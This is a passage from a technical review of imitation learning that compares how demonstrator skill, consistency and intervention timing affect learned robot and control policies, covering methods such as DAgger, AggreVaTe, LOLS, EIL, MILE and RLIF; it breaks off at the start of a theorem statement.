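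All six of those operators did well enough to be useful, but people without any training can be much worse. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) trained the same type of policy separately on Mandlekar and colleagues' mixed data and on 300 demonstrations per task from 15 lay users. With the lay users' data, success fell from 91 to 31 per cent on the can and from 87 to 44 per cent on the nut, even though those policies had more time for each attempt.

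Much of this loss came from the worst demonstrations. Sojib and colleagues gave each demonstration a score that rises with shaking and abrupt corrections, then discarded the half with the highest scores. Training on the rest raised success to 86 per cent on the can task and 79 per cent on the nut task. Discarding half according to the datasets' own quality labels helped less, giving 71 and 73 per cent, so the qualities that people notice in a demonstration may not be the ones that most affect learning. Filtering also worked less well for policies that relied on camera images, whose success on the can task rose only from 5 to 21 per cent.

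Sojib and colleagues then took a robot to a retirement facility, where five older adults taught it to open a microwave. The robot started with π0.5, a strong general-purpose model with broad training in manipulation, but this pretraining did not make up for poor demonstrations of the new task. After further training on each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts on average, with a range from 0 to 35 per cent. Removing the roughest 40 per cent of the demonstrations raised the average to 38 per cent.

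### Demonstrators who always succeed

So far, less skilled demonstrators have mostly been slower or less successful. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), Sun, Zhu and Howard held success constant by scripting simulated demonstrations of grasping and peg insertion that all completed the task. One set kept the path, gripper angle and timing consistent, and each of the other sets varied only one of these. Every policy learned from 30 demonstrations.

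| Demonstrations | Grasping success | Insertion success |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Varied path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Varied gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Varied timing | 2.5% | 0% |

Measured by success, none of these demonstrators has a suboptimality gap, so the entire loss is imitation gap. A larger dataset might reduce this loss. Sun and colleagues chose the smallest number of demonstrations that reliably gave good results in their setup, which limits how much variety the dataset can contain.

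They then tried to teach people to be consistent. Twenty novices demonstrated how to grasp and lift a prism. Half then practised with a headset that showed the desired path, grip and speed, and the other half practised the same number of times without this guidance. Afterwards everyone recorded new demonstrations unaided. Policies trained on the guided group's demonstrations succeeded 75 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent before practice, while the other group's went from 17 to 15 per cent.

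The guided group's advantage carried over to a cube that was not used in the guided practice (91 against 25 per cent) and to a longer task with two objects (55 against 0 per cent). Two months later, with no further practice, both groups taught robots to grasp five kinds of fruit. The guided group's policies succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, compared with 46 per cent for the other group. Every demonstration in the original sessions had completed the task, so checking for task completion would not have distinguished the two groups.

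The learner also has to observe the cues the expert responds to, or consistent actions can look inconsistent. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) warns that cues on an operator's display may be missing from the policy's observations, like the block that was outside the robot's camera view.

The interface can matter more than the person. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), three lay users each recorded demonstrations with their own hands, with a 3D mouse and with a virtual-reality controller. The resulting policies succeeded in 87, 46 and 12 per cent of attempts on average. Results with the hand recordings were similar for all three people, while those with either controller varied widely. The study compares whole systems, including the software that converts hand movements into robot movements, but it shows that a single skill grade for each person would predict little about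 how well the policies perform. A poor interface may also handicap the robot. On a hammering task in *ImMimic* (2025), operators of two robot hands succeeded in at most 30 per cent of their attempts, and the trained policies in at most 20 per cent. The hands may have been difficult for both humans and policies to control, so these figures don't establish that a policy's performance falls in proportion to its demonstrator's.

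### Graded experts in patient scheduling

Outside robotics, the expert is often an optimisation program whose quality an engineer can set. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) studies a clinic with four physicians and about 100 patients. As each patient calls, the policy assigns them to a physician or turns them away. The penalty is 200 for turning away an urgent patient, 50 for turning away any other patient, and smaller for assigning a patient to a physician they did not prefer. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good policy keeps some capacity free for them.

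The expert samples 30 possible sequences of future calls and looks for the decision that does best on average across them. It stops once it can prove its solution is within a set percentage of the best possible. Gawas and colleagues loosened this tolerance from 1 to 10 per cent and trained a learner with DAgger at each setting. The learner's average cost rose by less than 3 per cent, from 1,671 to 1,716, while training time fell from 99 hours to 26.

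This decline is much gentler than in the robot simulations, but the experts also cover a much narrower range of quality. A simple rule that gives patients their preferred physician whenever possible has a cost of 3,380, and the expert at a very strict tolerance has a cost of 1,647. On a scale where the rule scores 0 and that expert scores 100, the learner falls from about 99 to 96 as the expert gets worse. The tolerance also sets only the maximum error, and the program often finds a better solution than the tolerance requires. The experiment shows that small imperfections in a good expert do little harm here, but it doesn't test an expert as weak as a 10 per cent expert.

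Gawas and colleagues also tried an expert with perfect foresight, which is given every future call. Its cost was 1,299, far lower than any policy could achieve without that information, but the learner that cloned it had a cost of 2,137. A learner that cloned the expert with 30 sampled futures had a cost of 1,679. The expert with foresight accepts or rejects patients based on future calls that are not in the learner's input, so the learner copies its decisions without a way to determine when they are right.

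DAgger reduced the cost of the learner trained on the expert with foresight by 8.5 per cent, to 1,957, because that expert had to plan again from the situations that the learner's own decisions created. It changed the other learner's cost by only 0.2 per cent. Even with DAgger, the expert with foresight produced the worse learner, despite being the best performer.

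## Can a learner beat its demonstrator without learning from interventions?

HG-DAgger outscored its two weaker experts on the pen task, presumably because it started from better demonstrations. A learner can also beat everyone whose data it trains on, but only if it has an assumption about how the demonstrators err or some information about which actions are good. Plain imitation supplies neither.

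### Taking the most common action

Suppose a task has ten steps, with two possible actions at each, and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. The expert takes the right action 60 per cent of the time at every step, whatever happened before. Her chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A clone that reproduces her probabilities has the same chance, but one that always takes her most common action at each step succeeds every time.

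This takes a lot of data. Only 0.6⁹ of her attempts, about 1 per cent, reach the tenth step without a mistake, so a thousand demonstrations contain about ten examples of the last decision. A majority vote over ten examples picks the right action only 73 per cent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

The method also works only if the right action is the most common one at every step. Suppose that at one of the ten steps the expert takes the wrong action 60 per cent of the time. She still succeeds in 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.4 per cent, of attempts. The clone takes the wrong action at that step every time, so it never succeeds.

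The same reasoning applies to multiple demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe a model outperforming the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that exact imitation cannot achieve this when every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given example. With unlimited data, the model gives each action the average of the probabilities the experts give it, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

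Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options, can let a learner beat its demonstrators. At a temperature of 1, the model samples actions with the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the model beats a single expert who errs uniformly at random. It also beats a group in which each expert is perfect in one area and acts at random elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one area.

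They tested this with chess. Their networks learned to predict the next character in written records of Lichess games, without seeing the board or being told the rules. Three networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature near 0, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at around 1500, while the 1500 network did not play better than the players it learned from.

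Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the weakest network raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed to improve because stronger players vary less in their moves. In positions common enough to compare, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that this pattern does not hold between 1500 and 2000. On this account, players stay at 1500 mostly because of weaknesses they share, which a vote cannot remove. However, the experiment changed skill and variety together, so it does not separate their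 effects.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly by training a language model on text from simulated experts writing about invented facts. In one setting, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The 20 or so experts who know a fact agree on it, while the others' wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer can be the most common one without a majority. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

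Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so their errors are not independent. A model can still do better than any one person if people write mainly about what they know, because then most of the data on each subject come from those who understand it. In the simulations, accuracy was nearly perfect with enough specialists, even when each knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The equivalent in robotics would be for people who are bad at inserting pegs to seldom demonstrate it. But a supervisor who records the whole task supplies as much data on her weak steps as on her strong ones.

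### Working out whose data to trust

If demonstrators differ in skill, a comparison between them may show which data are good. Beliaev and colleagues compare demonstrators on the assumption that a mistake is a uniformly random action. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow mistakes to follow a pattern. They treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of two sources:

data of demonstrator i = αᵢ × (data from an optimal policy) + (1 − αᵢ) × (data from a weak policy).

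Everyone shares the same two policies, and only the proportion αᵢ, the demonstrator's expertise, differs.

Take two demonstrators who supply equal amounts of data and have expertise of 0.9 and 0.1. An action from the optimal policy comes from the first of them nine times out of ten. So a classifier that learns to guess who produced an action also learns, indirectly, to tell good actions from bad. If the expertise levels are known, a formula converts its guesses into a score for each action, the probability that it came from the optimal policy. Since the levels are not known, Pan and colleagues start with random ones and alternate between two steps:

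1. Fit the scores, taking the current expertise levels as correct.
2. Set each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5.

If the estimated levels end up almost equal, the procedure starts again, because demonstrators of equal skill offer nothing to compare.

The comparison sorts the actions into two groups but can't show which group is the good one, because replacing every α with 1 − α and swapping the two policies explains the data equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels of five actions, though they found that checking one works about as well. This check requires little human judgement, but it determines which of the two policies the learner will aim for.

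The learner then trains in the environment by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − score) as its reward, while its own behaviour is used to refine the scores. Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots with six demonstrators. The optimal policy came from the end of a long training run, and the weak policy from an early point in the same run. Expertise ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 in the hardest setting and from 0.1 to 0.9 in an easier one.

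Pan and colleagues do not list a return for each demonstrator, so the estimates below average the returns of the two policies, weighted by their proportions in the best demonstrator. The reported averages for the whole dataset also match this kind of weighted average.

| Task | Best demonstrator, expertise 0.15 | Learner | Best demonstrator, expertise 0.9 | Learner | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
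| Ant | 2,091 | 5,932 | 6,216 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,818 | 7,335 | 14,756 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 86 | 195 | 310 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 1,317 | 2,962 | 5,131 | 3,959 | 5,639 |

In the hardest setting the learner beats its best demonstrator on all four tasks. In the easier setting its reward is higher than before, but it doesn't beat the best demonstrator on any task, although it comes close on Ant and Swimmer. In both settings it performs worse than the optimal policy that produced part of the data. The method can recover good behaviour that demonstrators show only occasionally, which helps a lot when all of them are poor but little when one is already good.

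These demonstrators also fit the model exactly, because Pan and colleagues built their data by mixing two policies. The method has a parameter for the share of the data to treat as optimal, and the experiments set it to the true share, which an engineer would not know. In the hardest test on Ant, where the true share was 10 per cent, the learner's return was 5,932. Doubling the parameter to 20 per cent cut the return to 1,756, while halving it made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer.

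Pan and colleagues prove that maximising the reward recovers the optimal policy under four strict conditions. The scores have to be exactly right, and the learner has to be able to represent the optimal policy. The demonstrations have to cover every state that any policy available to the learner could reach, and every action it could take there. A walking robot breaks this condition if it can fall over in a way that no demonstrator did. Finally, no policy can get more reward by concentrating on a few high-scoring actions than the optimal policy gets by doing the whole task.

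Estimating the expertise levels also requires assuming that the data contain some actions that are certainly optimal and some that certainly are not. Strictly speaking, this assumption conflicts with the theorem, which requires every score to be below 1 so that the reward stays finite.

Another approach is to have someone rank whole demonstrations from worst to best. A program then searches for a reward function that fits the ranking, and the learner maximises that function in the environment. Suppose three attempts leave the peg 8, 5 and 3 mm from the hole and are ranked in that order. A reward that rises as the distance shrinks fits the ranking, and it gives an attempt that reaches the hole a higher score than any of the three. However, a reward for speed would fit equally well if the better attempts were also faster.

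*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. It adds increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy and assumes that more noise means worse performance. That assumption replaces the human judge, but it fails when the noise happens to disrupt one of the policy's bad habits.

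### Asking what an action leads to

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert's label is always "straight on", which is easy to predict, so a learner that drives off the cliff immediately may agree with the expert almost all the time.

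Their method, AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"), measures the consequences of an action instead:

1. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries an action there, which may be a random one.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the attempt.
4. The computer records the state, the action and the total cost from that step onwards.
5. The learner retrains on all the records so far, to choose the actions with the lowest expected cost.

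If we count returns instead of costs, step 4 gives a sample of Q^E(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert do the rest. This sample doesn't depend on what the expert would have done in state s. The extra information is the cost, which someone must be able to measure. Each attempt also yields only one record, whereas an attempt in DAgger yields a label for every step.

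A standard identity explains how this can produce a learner better than the expert. For any policy π,

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σₜ E[ Q^E(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − V^E(sₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the task and the states sₜ are those that π reaches. Each term is the gain from departing from the expert's policy for one step and then returning to it. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q^E makes every term zero or positive, because the expert's own choice earns V^E on average. It is therefore at least as good as the expert, and it is better if it ever reaches a state where some action beats the expert's choice.

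Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) note in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* that AggreVaTe generally cannot do better than a single step of improvement on the expert, because Q^E assumes that the expert makes all later decisions.

Suppose half of all attempts start with the peg resting on the rim of the hole, and half with the peg lifted clear. The supervisor always presses down at once, which works 40 per cent of the time from the rim and 30 per cent when the peg is lifted, so she averages 35 per cent. She never re-aligns a lifted peg before pressing, although she would then succeed 90 per cent of the time.

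With AggreVaTe, the learner tries an action and the supervisor then takes over. When the peg starts above the hole, the learner tries re-aligning it, the supervisor presses, and the attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the learner adopts re-aligning. When the peg starts on the rim, the learner tries lifting it, but the supervisor then presses without re-aligning and succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. Pressing straight from the rim succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so the learner chooses that instead. Its average success rate over the two starts is 65 per cent. The best policy lifts the peg off the rim, re-aligns it and succeeds 90 per cent of the time from either start.

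An expert who is too good can also mislead the learner. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road with low expected loss, so the learner chooses it. If no policy the learner can represent can stay on that road, the learner drives off a cliff, even though it could have managed the longer road.

In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) get past the one-step ceiling by letting the learner finish some of the attempts. Their method, LOLS ("locally optimal learning to search"), tries every action in each state the learner reaches. The expert then completes the attempt with probability β, and the current learner completes it otherwise. In the peg example, lifting the peg off the rim succeeds 30 per cent of the time when the expert finishes and 90 per cent when the learner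 does. With β = 0.5, the average is 60 per cent, which beats the 40 per cent for pressing, so the learner lifts the peg and succeeds 90 per cent of the time from both starts.

Chang and colleagues prove a bound on a weighted sum of the learner's shortfall relative to the expert (weight β) and its shortfall relative to versions of itself that change one decision (weight 1 − β). If training goes well, the learner either does about as well as the expert and has little to gain from changing any one decision, or beats the expert by a wide margin.

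They tested LOLS on dependency parsing, where a program works out which word in a sentence each other word depends on. One of their experts always made the best available move. Another did so only when the move was obvious and otherwise picked any legal one, and the worst expert picked every move arbitrarily. The scores are the percentages of words that the learner attached correctly:

| Expert | Expert finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
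|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Partly arbitrary | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When the expert finishes every attempt, replacing the optimal expert with the arbitrary one lowers the learner's score by 15 points. With LOLS, the score drops by only about one point. LOLS can rely less on the expert because the program checks every finished parse against a correct one from an annotated collection. With the arbitrary expert, nearly all the learner's information about good parsing must come from those annotations.

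The parsing results are much better than the theory guarantees in general. A policy is *locally optimal* if no change to a single decision would improve it. This is a weak standard, since changing two decisions at once might still help a great deal. Chang and colleagues prove that reaching even a locally optimal policy can take a number of updates that grows as 2^T, where T is the number of steps.

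In Chang and colleagues' construction, the learner has two actions at each step and its policy depends only on the step number, so a policy is a string of T zeros and ones. The algorithm can change one digit at a time, and it knows the exact loss of every policy it could move to. The losses can still be arranged so that every route to a local optimum passes through a huge number of policies, each slightly better than the last. A 50-step task like the peg insertion has 2^50 possible policies, or about 10¹⁵. This is a worst case, and they note that the construction does not apply to some common measures of error, such as the number of wrong labels in a sequence. But it rules out a general guarantee that a learner can start with a poor expert and improve to a local optimum in a reasonable time.

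### Adding a task reward

If the environment supplies a reward, the learner can start by imitating the expert and then improve by reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues' method, LOKI, imitates the expert for a random number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning. They prove that the result is nearly as good as if reinforcement learning had started from the expert's own policy. The learner can then surpass a weak expert, but the expert's weakness may still affect the final result, because reinforcement learning of this kind is only guaranteed to approach a local optimum.

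LOKI was tested on five simulated control tasks, with an expert whose training had been stopped early. On a two-legged walking task, the expert had trained for 100 rounds. A variant of DAgger matched it in about 15 but did not exceed it. LOKI improved just as fast at first, then passed the expert and ended up performing as well as a policy whose training had started from the expert's policy.

Two other methods in the comparison judged actions partly by an estimate of the expert's value function. They beat the expert at swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target, but on the hopping task and the two walking tasks they did worse than reinforcement learning without an expert. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, because the estimate came from states the expert had visited and was unreliable in the states the learner reached. In such states, the estimated values can be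 a worse guide than the expert's actions.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combine a reward with demonstrations that contain no actions. Their method is a form of *implicit imitation*, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as learning from a record of how the state changed. An engineer might have only such a record if, for example, the demonstrator is a person on film. The learner, called DIIQN, explores the environment and compares the effects of its own actions with the recorded changes. When an action produces nearly the same change of state as a recorded step, DIIQN assumes the expert took that action.

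DIIQN then has to decide how far to follow the expert. At each update it weighs two training losses, one computed from the expert's step and one from its own. The weight on the expert's step is

Φ = min( ΔQ × w, ε ).

ΔQ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the learner's current value function assigns a higher value to the expert's action than to the learner's. The factor w, also at most 1, grows with the amount of training near that state, so an untrained value function has little influence. The last term, ε, measures how closely the learner has matched the expert's step, and it caps the whole weight.

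For example, if ΔQ = 0.9, w = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, then Φ = 0.45, and the two losses count about equally. Once the learner has found a better action and trained on it thoroughly, ΔQ might fall to 0.1 and w rise to 1. Then Φ = 0.1, and the learner mostly follows its own experience. The learner therefore uses its value function to judge when the expert has stopped being useful, and that value function depends on the reward.

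The recordings contain no rewards either, so in the loss for the expert's step, DIIQN uses the reward the learner received for its own action in a similar state. This does little harm where most steps give no reward, but it could mislead the learner where the two actions give different rewards.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that DIIQN earned returns up to 130 per cent higher than DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses no expert. They also report that it consistently outperforms earlier implicit imitation methods, which cannot exceed the expert. Because DQN learns from reward alone, the 130 per cent measures how much the recordings helped, not how far the learner surpassed the people or programs in them. In a second version of the method, the expert and the learner have different sets of actions, as a person and a simple robot might. The learner looks for a series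 of its own moves that rejoins the expert's path a few steps later. This version learned up to 64 per cent faster than the methods it was compared with.

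## How can the decision to intervene teach more than the correction?

The supervisor with the unsteady hand can see that a peg is about to jam before she can do anything useful about it. HG-DAgger trains only on the movement she then makes with the mouse. Expert Intervention Learning and MILE also train on when she steps in and when she leaves the arm alone. RLIF, the method that Luo and colleagues compared with DAgger, trains on her decision to step in without imitating the correction.

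### Stepping in and holding back

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume in *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL) that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough. She does not intervene while the learner keeps to these, even if she would have acted differently. As soon as the learner strays from them, she takes over and steers it back.

If people supervise like this, every attempt supplies judgements as well as corrections. The learner fits a score Q(s, a) to them and always takes the action with the lowest score. Despite the letter, this Q is not a value function. It is a cost that predicts no future reward and only has to meet three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

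- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the learner's actions that the expert let pass.
- Q(s, a) > B for the learner's last actions before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every action a that the expert took while in control and every alternative a′ in the same state.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. With only the last condition, which concerns the correction, EIL would amount to HG-DAgger.

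Spencer and colleagues use a small example to show what the other two conditions add. The learner starts at a fork. Going right is safe, but going left leads to a second fork, where the expert always takes over and goes left again. A learner that goes left at both forks matches every correction, so HG-DAgger does not penalise it, even though the expert has to step in on every attempt. EIL penalises the first left turn because a takeover followed it.

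The engineer has to decide how many of the learner's actions before each takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car whose controller plans 15 steps ahead, so they counted the last 15 steps as bad. They report that a poor choice of this number makes EIL gradually more like HG-DAgger.

When a person supervised the real car on a sharp right turn, EIL took longer than HG-DAgger to learn to avoid collisions, needing 311 steps of human control and 1,120 steps in all, compared with 223 and 560. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved from side to side. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger had trained mostly on emergency recoveries, while EIL had also trained on the smooth driving that the supervisor did not interrupt.

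How readily the expert steps in also matters. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a programmed expert took over and found that an intermediate threshold worked best. The learner had little to learn from when the expert almost never intervened, but intervening at the slightest fault kept it from reaching the varied states from which it would have learned most.

EIL still copies the correction, which can cause problems even when the expert is competent. A reviewer of the first version of the method, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented in 2020, imagined an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Either choice is fine, but the last condition then requires the score for left to be both lower and higher than the score for right.

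Spencer and colleagues also tested EIL with an inconsistent, suboptimal expert in a racing game where the learner steers using the image on the screen. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each steering action. It often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it failed to intervene in some bad states and intervened in some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent or suboptimal expert limits how well the learner can perform.

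The experiment does not show which of the expert's faults set that ceiling, because the same network chose the corrections and decided when to make them. The learner also computed its scores using features from the expert's network, so it may have missed the same things the expert did. Still, using the timing of interventions did not protect EIL from an expert that was as unreliable at deciding when to intervene as it was at driving.

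EIL's guarantee also depends on what the expert considers good enough. Spencer and colleagues prove that, over enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies violates the conditions about as little as the best available score function would. This holds even without the condition on corrections, so in principle an emergency-stop button is enough. But if the expert has low standards, the guarantee only covers meeting those standards.

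### Modelling why a person steps in

EIL treats every step without a takeover as approved, but people may have other reasons to hold back. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that moves its arm quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Most people would stop it. If the jar were plastic, many would let the robot carry on, although its movement would be just as clumsy. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do, how bad the result would be, and how much effort it takes to intervene.

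MILE (short for "model-based intervention learning") puts these into a formula. Let a be the action the person would take and a′ the action she expects from the robot. She has to decide before she sees what the robot does, so a′ comes from her mental model of it. The probability that she intervenes is

P(intervene | s, a) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ),

where c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. To get the overall probability in a state, one averages over the actions she might take.

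Suppose the peg has jammed and she would lift it. If lifting is worth 2 more than what she expects the robot to do, and c = 1, she steps in with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. If she expects the robot to do as well as she would, the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent. It is also about 16 per cent if lifting is worth 2 more but the controls are so awkward that c = 3.

The learner does not know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that the person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The difference between two values is then the difference between two log-probabilities under her policy π_h:

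Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π_h(a|s) − log π_h(a′|s).

So a model of how the expert acts also predicts when she intervenes. MILE trains one neural network to represent her policy and another to represent her mental model of the robot. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks together predict whether she intervened at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy network predicts her corrections. After training, the robot runs the policy network.

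A step without an intervention can therefore change the policy. If the networks gave an 84 per cent chance that the expert would take over and she did not, training makes the robot's expected action more probable relative to the one she would have chosen. Training can also change the mental model, as if she had expected something better from the robot. A single step does not show which explanation is right.

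The supervisor with the unsteady hand does not fit this model. In the model, the same Q determines what she does and when she steps in, so she should seldom take an action she knows is bad. In reality, she recognises a bad push and makes one anyway. Since the robot ends up running an estimate of her policy, training on more of her corrections pulls it towards her unsteady movements.

In simulation, however, MILE outperformed its expert on two tasks, opening a drawer and inserting a peg. It matched the intervening expert's success rate within ten rounds of one attempt each, then exceeded it. Korkmaz and Bıyık do not explain how, but the expert's errors may have been partly random, so that the learner averaged them out. The comparison with other methods gave MILE an advantage, because the simulated expert used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene.

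The results with people don't have this problem. Korkmaz and Bıyık had a person supervise a robot arm as it learned to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole. After four rounds of three attempts, MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the other imitation methods had barely improved. In a study with ten participants, MILE's formula also predicted takeovers better than a standard neural classifier.

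### Reinforcement learning from interventions

Luo and colleagues give up imitating the expert. Their premise is that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. In RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), the takeover itself supplies the reward:

1. The engineer may start the dataset with a few demonstrations, with a reward of 0 at every step.
2. The learner performs the task while the expert watches.
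3. If the expert takes over, the computer gives the learner's previous step a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the steps that the expert controls. The expert can return control after a few steps and may intervene again later in the attempt.
4. All the steps join the dataset. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to make the discounted sum of these rewards as high as possible, and the procedure returns to step 2.

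The learner never receives the task reward and is never trained to reproduce the expert's actions. A correction enters the dataset just as the learner's own steps do, as a record of the state, the action taken and what happened next.

Because the data come from the expert and from many earlier versions of the learner, the training method has to be *off-policy*, that is, able to evaluate one policy using steps that other policies took. Luo and colleagues use an existing method called RLPD without changing it. For each recorded step from s to s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

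r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward of 0 or −1 and a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′.

Through the second term, the blame for an intervention reaches earlier actions. Take a car approaching an obstacle, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it keeps its speed (action a), it comes so close that the safety driver takes over whatever it does next, and the attempt ends. If it slows down, it passes safely and nobody intervenes. The values are then:

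- In the state close to the obstacle, every action has a value of −1.
- Keeping speed brings no intervention at that step, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.
- Slowing down has a value of 0.

The RLIF learner therefore slows down and no longer gets into emergencies, so it doesn't need to learn how to brake in one. HG-DAgger would copy only the driver's emergency braking.

An action one step earlier that leads only to keeping speed has a value of −0.81, and the penalty keeps shrinking for earlier steps. EIL needed an engineer to decide to blame 15 steps, whereas here the discount factor determines how quickly the blame fades. Luo and colleagues use a discount of 0.99, so an action that makes the intervention inevitable still has a value of about −0.90 ten steps beforehand, which is a full second at the robot arm's rate.

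Penalties can add up if the intervention doesn't end the attempt. If the expert would interrupt the learner at every step from now on, the discounted penalties total −1/(1 − γ), or −10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) prove a general version of the car example in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They assume that at least one policy never triggers an intervention. Any policy that avoids interventions as well as possible then also avoids every action that leads to a state where an intervention is inevitable, even if nobody has ever interrupted that action.

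Luo and colleagues checked this mechanism on a six-by-six grid. The learner had to get from one corner to the opposite one along a particular route, and a simulated expert intervened when it chose badly. The researchers could compute the values exactly, so estimation errors played no part. After 20 rounds, RLIF followed the whole route correctly. Its values still differed from the true ones, as one would expect, since the learner can infer from interventions which squares to avoid, but not how bad each one is.

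### A simulated expert that judges better than it acts

For larger tests, Luo and colleagues used their simulated experts, which act by one policy, π_E, and judge by the reference value function Q_ref of another, π_ref. At every step the expert intervenes

- with probability β if Q_ref(s, π_E(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,
- with probability 1 − β otherwise.

The expert usually steps in when its own action is better than the learner's by more than δ, as measured by the reference value function. With β = 0.95, it fails to intervene on 5 per cent of such steps and intervenes unnecessarily on 5 per cent of the others. Even a perfect learner is therefore interrupted about once in every 20 steps.

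In practice, Luo and colleagues found that a relative margin worked better than a fixed δ. The expert intervenes when the value of the learner's action is less than 97 per cent of the value of the expert's own.

This expert judges each moment separately, as do the people in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real people tend to step in when the robot has stopped making progress.

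RLIF's scores with these experts were:

| Task (scores of the three experts) | Strong expert | Middling expert | Weak expert | Cloning the starting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (90, 40, 10) | 88.5 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Walker2d (110, 70, 20) | 109.0 | 99.7 | 102.9 | 44.5 |
| Hopper (110, 40, 15) | 109.2 | 108.4 | 108.0 | 64.8 |

On Hopper, replacing an expert that scores 110 with one that scores 15 lowers the learner's score by about one point. The drop on Walker2d is six points. HG-DAgger scored below 30 on all three tasks with the same weak experts.

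The results on the pen task are less clear. The learner scores 24 points lower with the weak expert than with the strong one. With the weak expert it scores 64.0 ± 17.6 across runs, and a clone of the starting data scores 54.1 ± 14.2, so the learner's advantage may be chance. Both scores are still far above the weak expert's own success rate of 10 per cent.

The value of a good signal about when to intervene also depends heavily on the training method. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with implicit Q-learning, a method designed to learn from a fixed dataset, in place of RLPD. The experts intervened by the same rule, but the scores with the weak experts fell to 41 on the pen task, 47 on Walker2d and 25 on Hopper. The scores with the strong experts were no better overall, at 43, 20 and 26.

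RLIF also needs a lot of data. When Korkmaz and Bıyık gave each method only as many interventions as MILE collected in 15 attempts, RLIF tied with MILE on peg insertion but was unreliable on the other three tasks. They suspect RLIF had too few samples.

### What the theorem promises

Luo and colleagues support these results with a bound on the suboptimality gap. Let π̃ be a policy that maximises the intervention reward. Their Theorem 6.3 is

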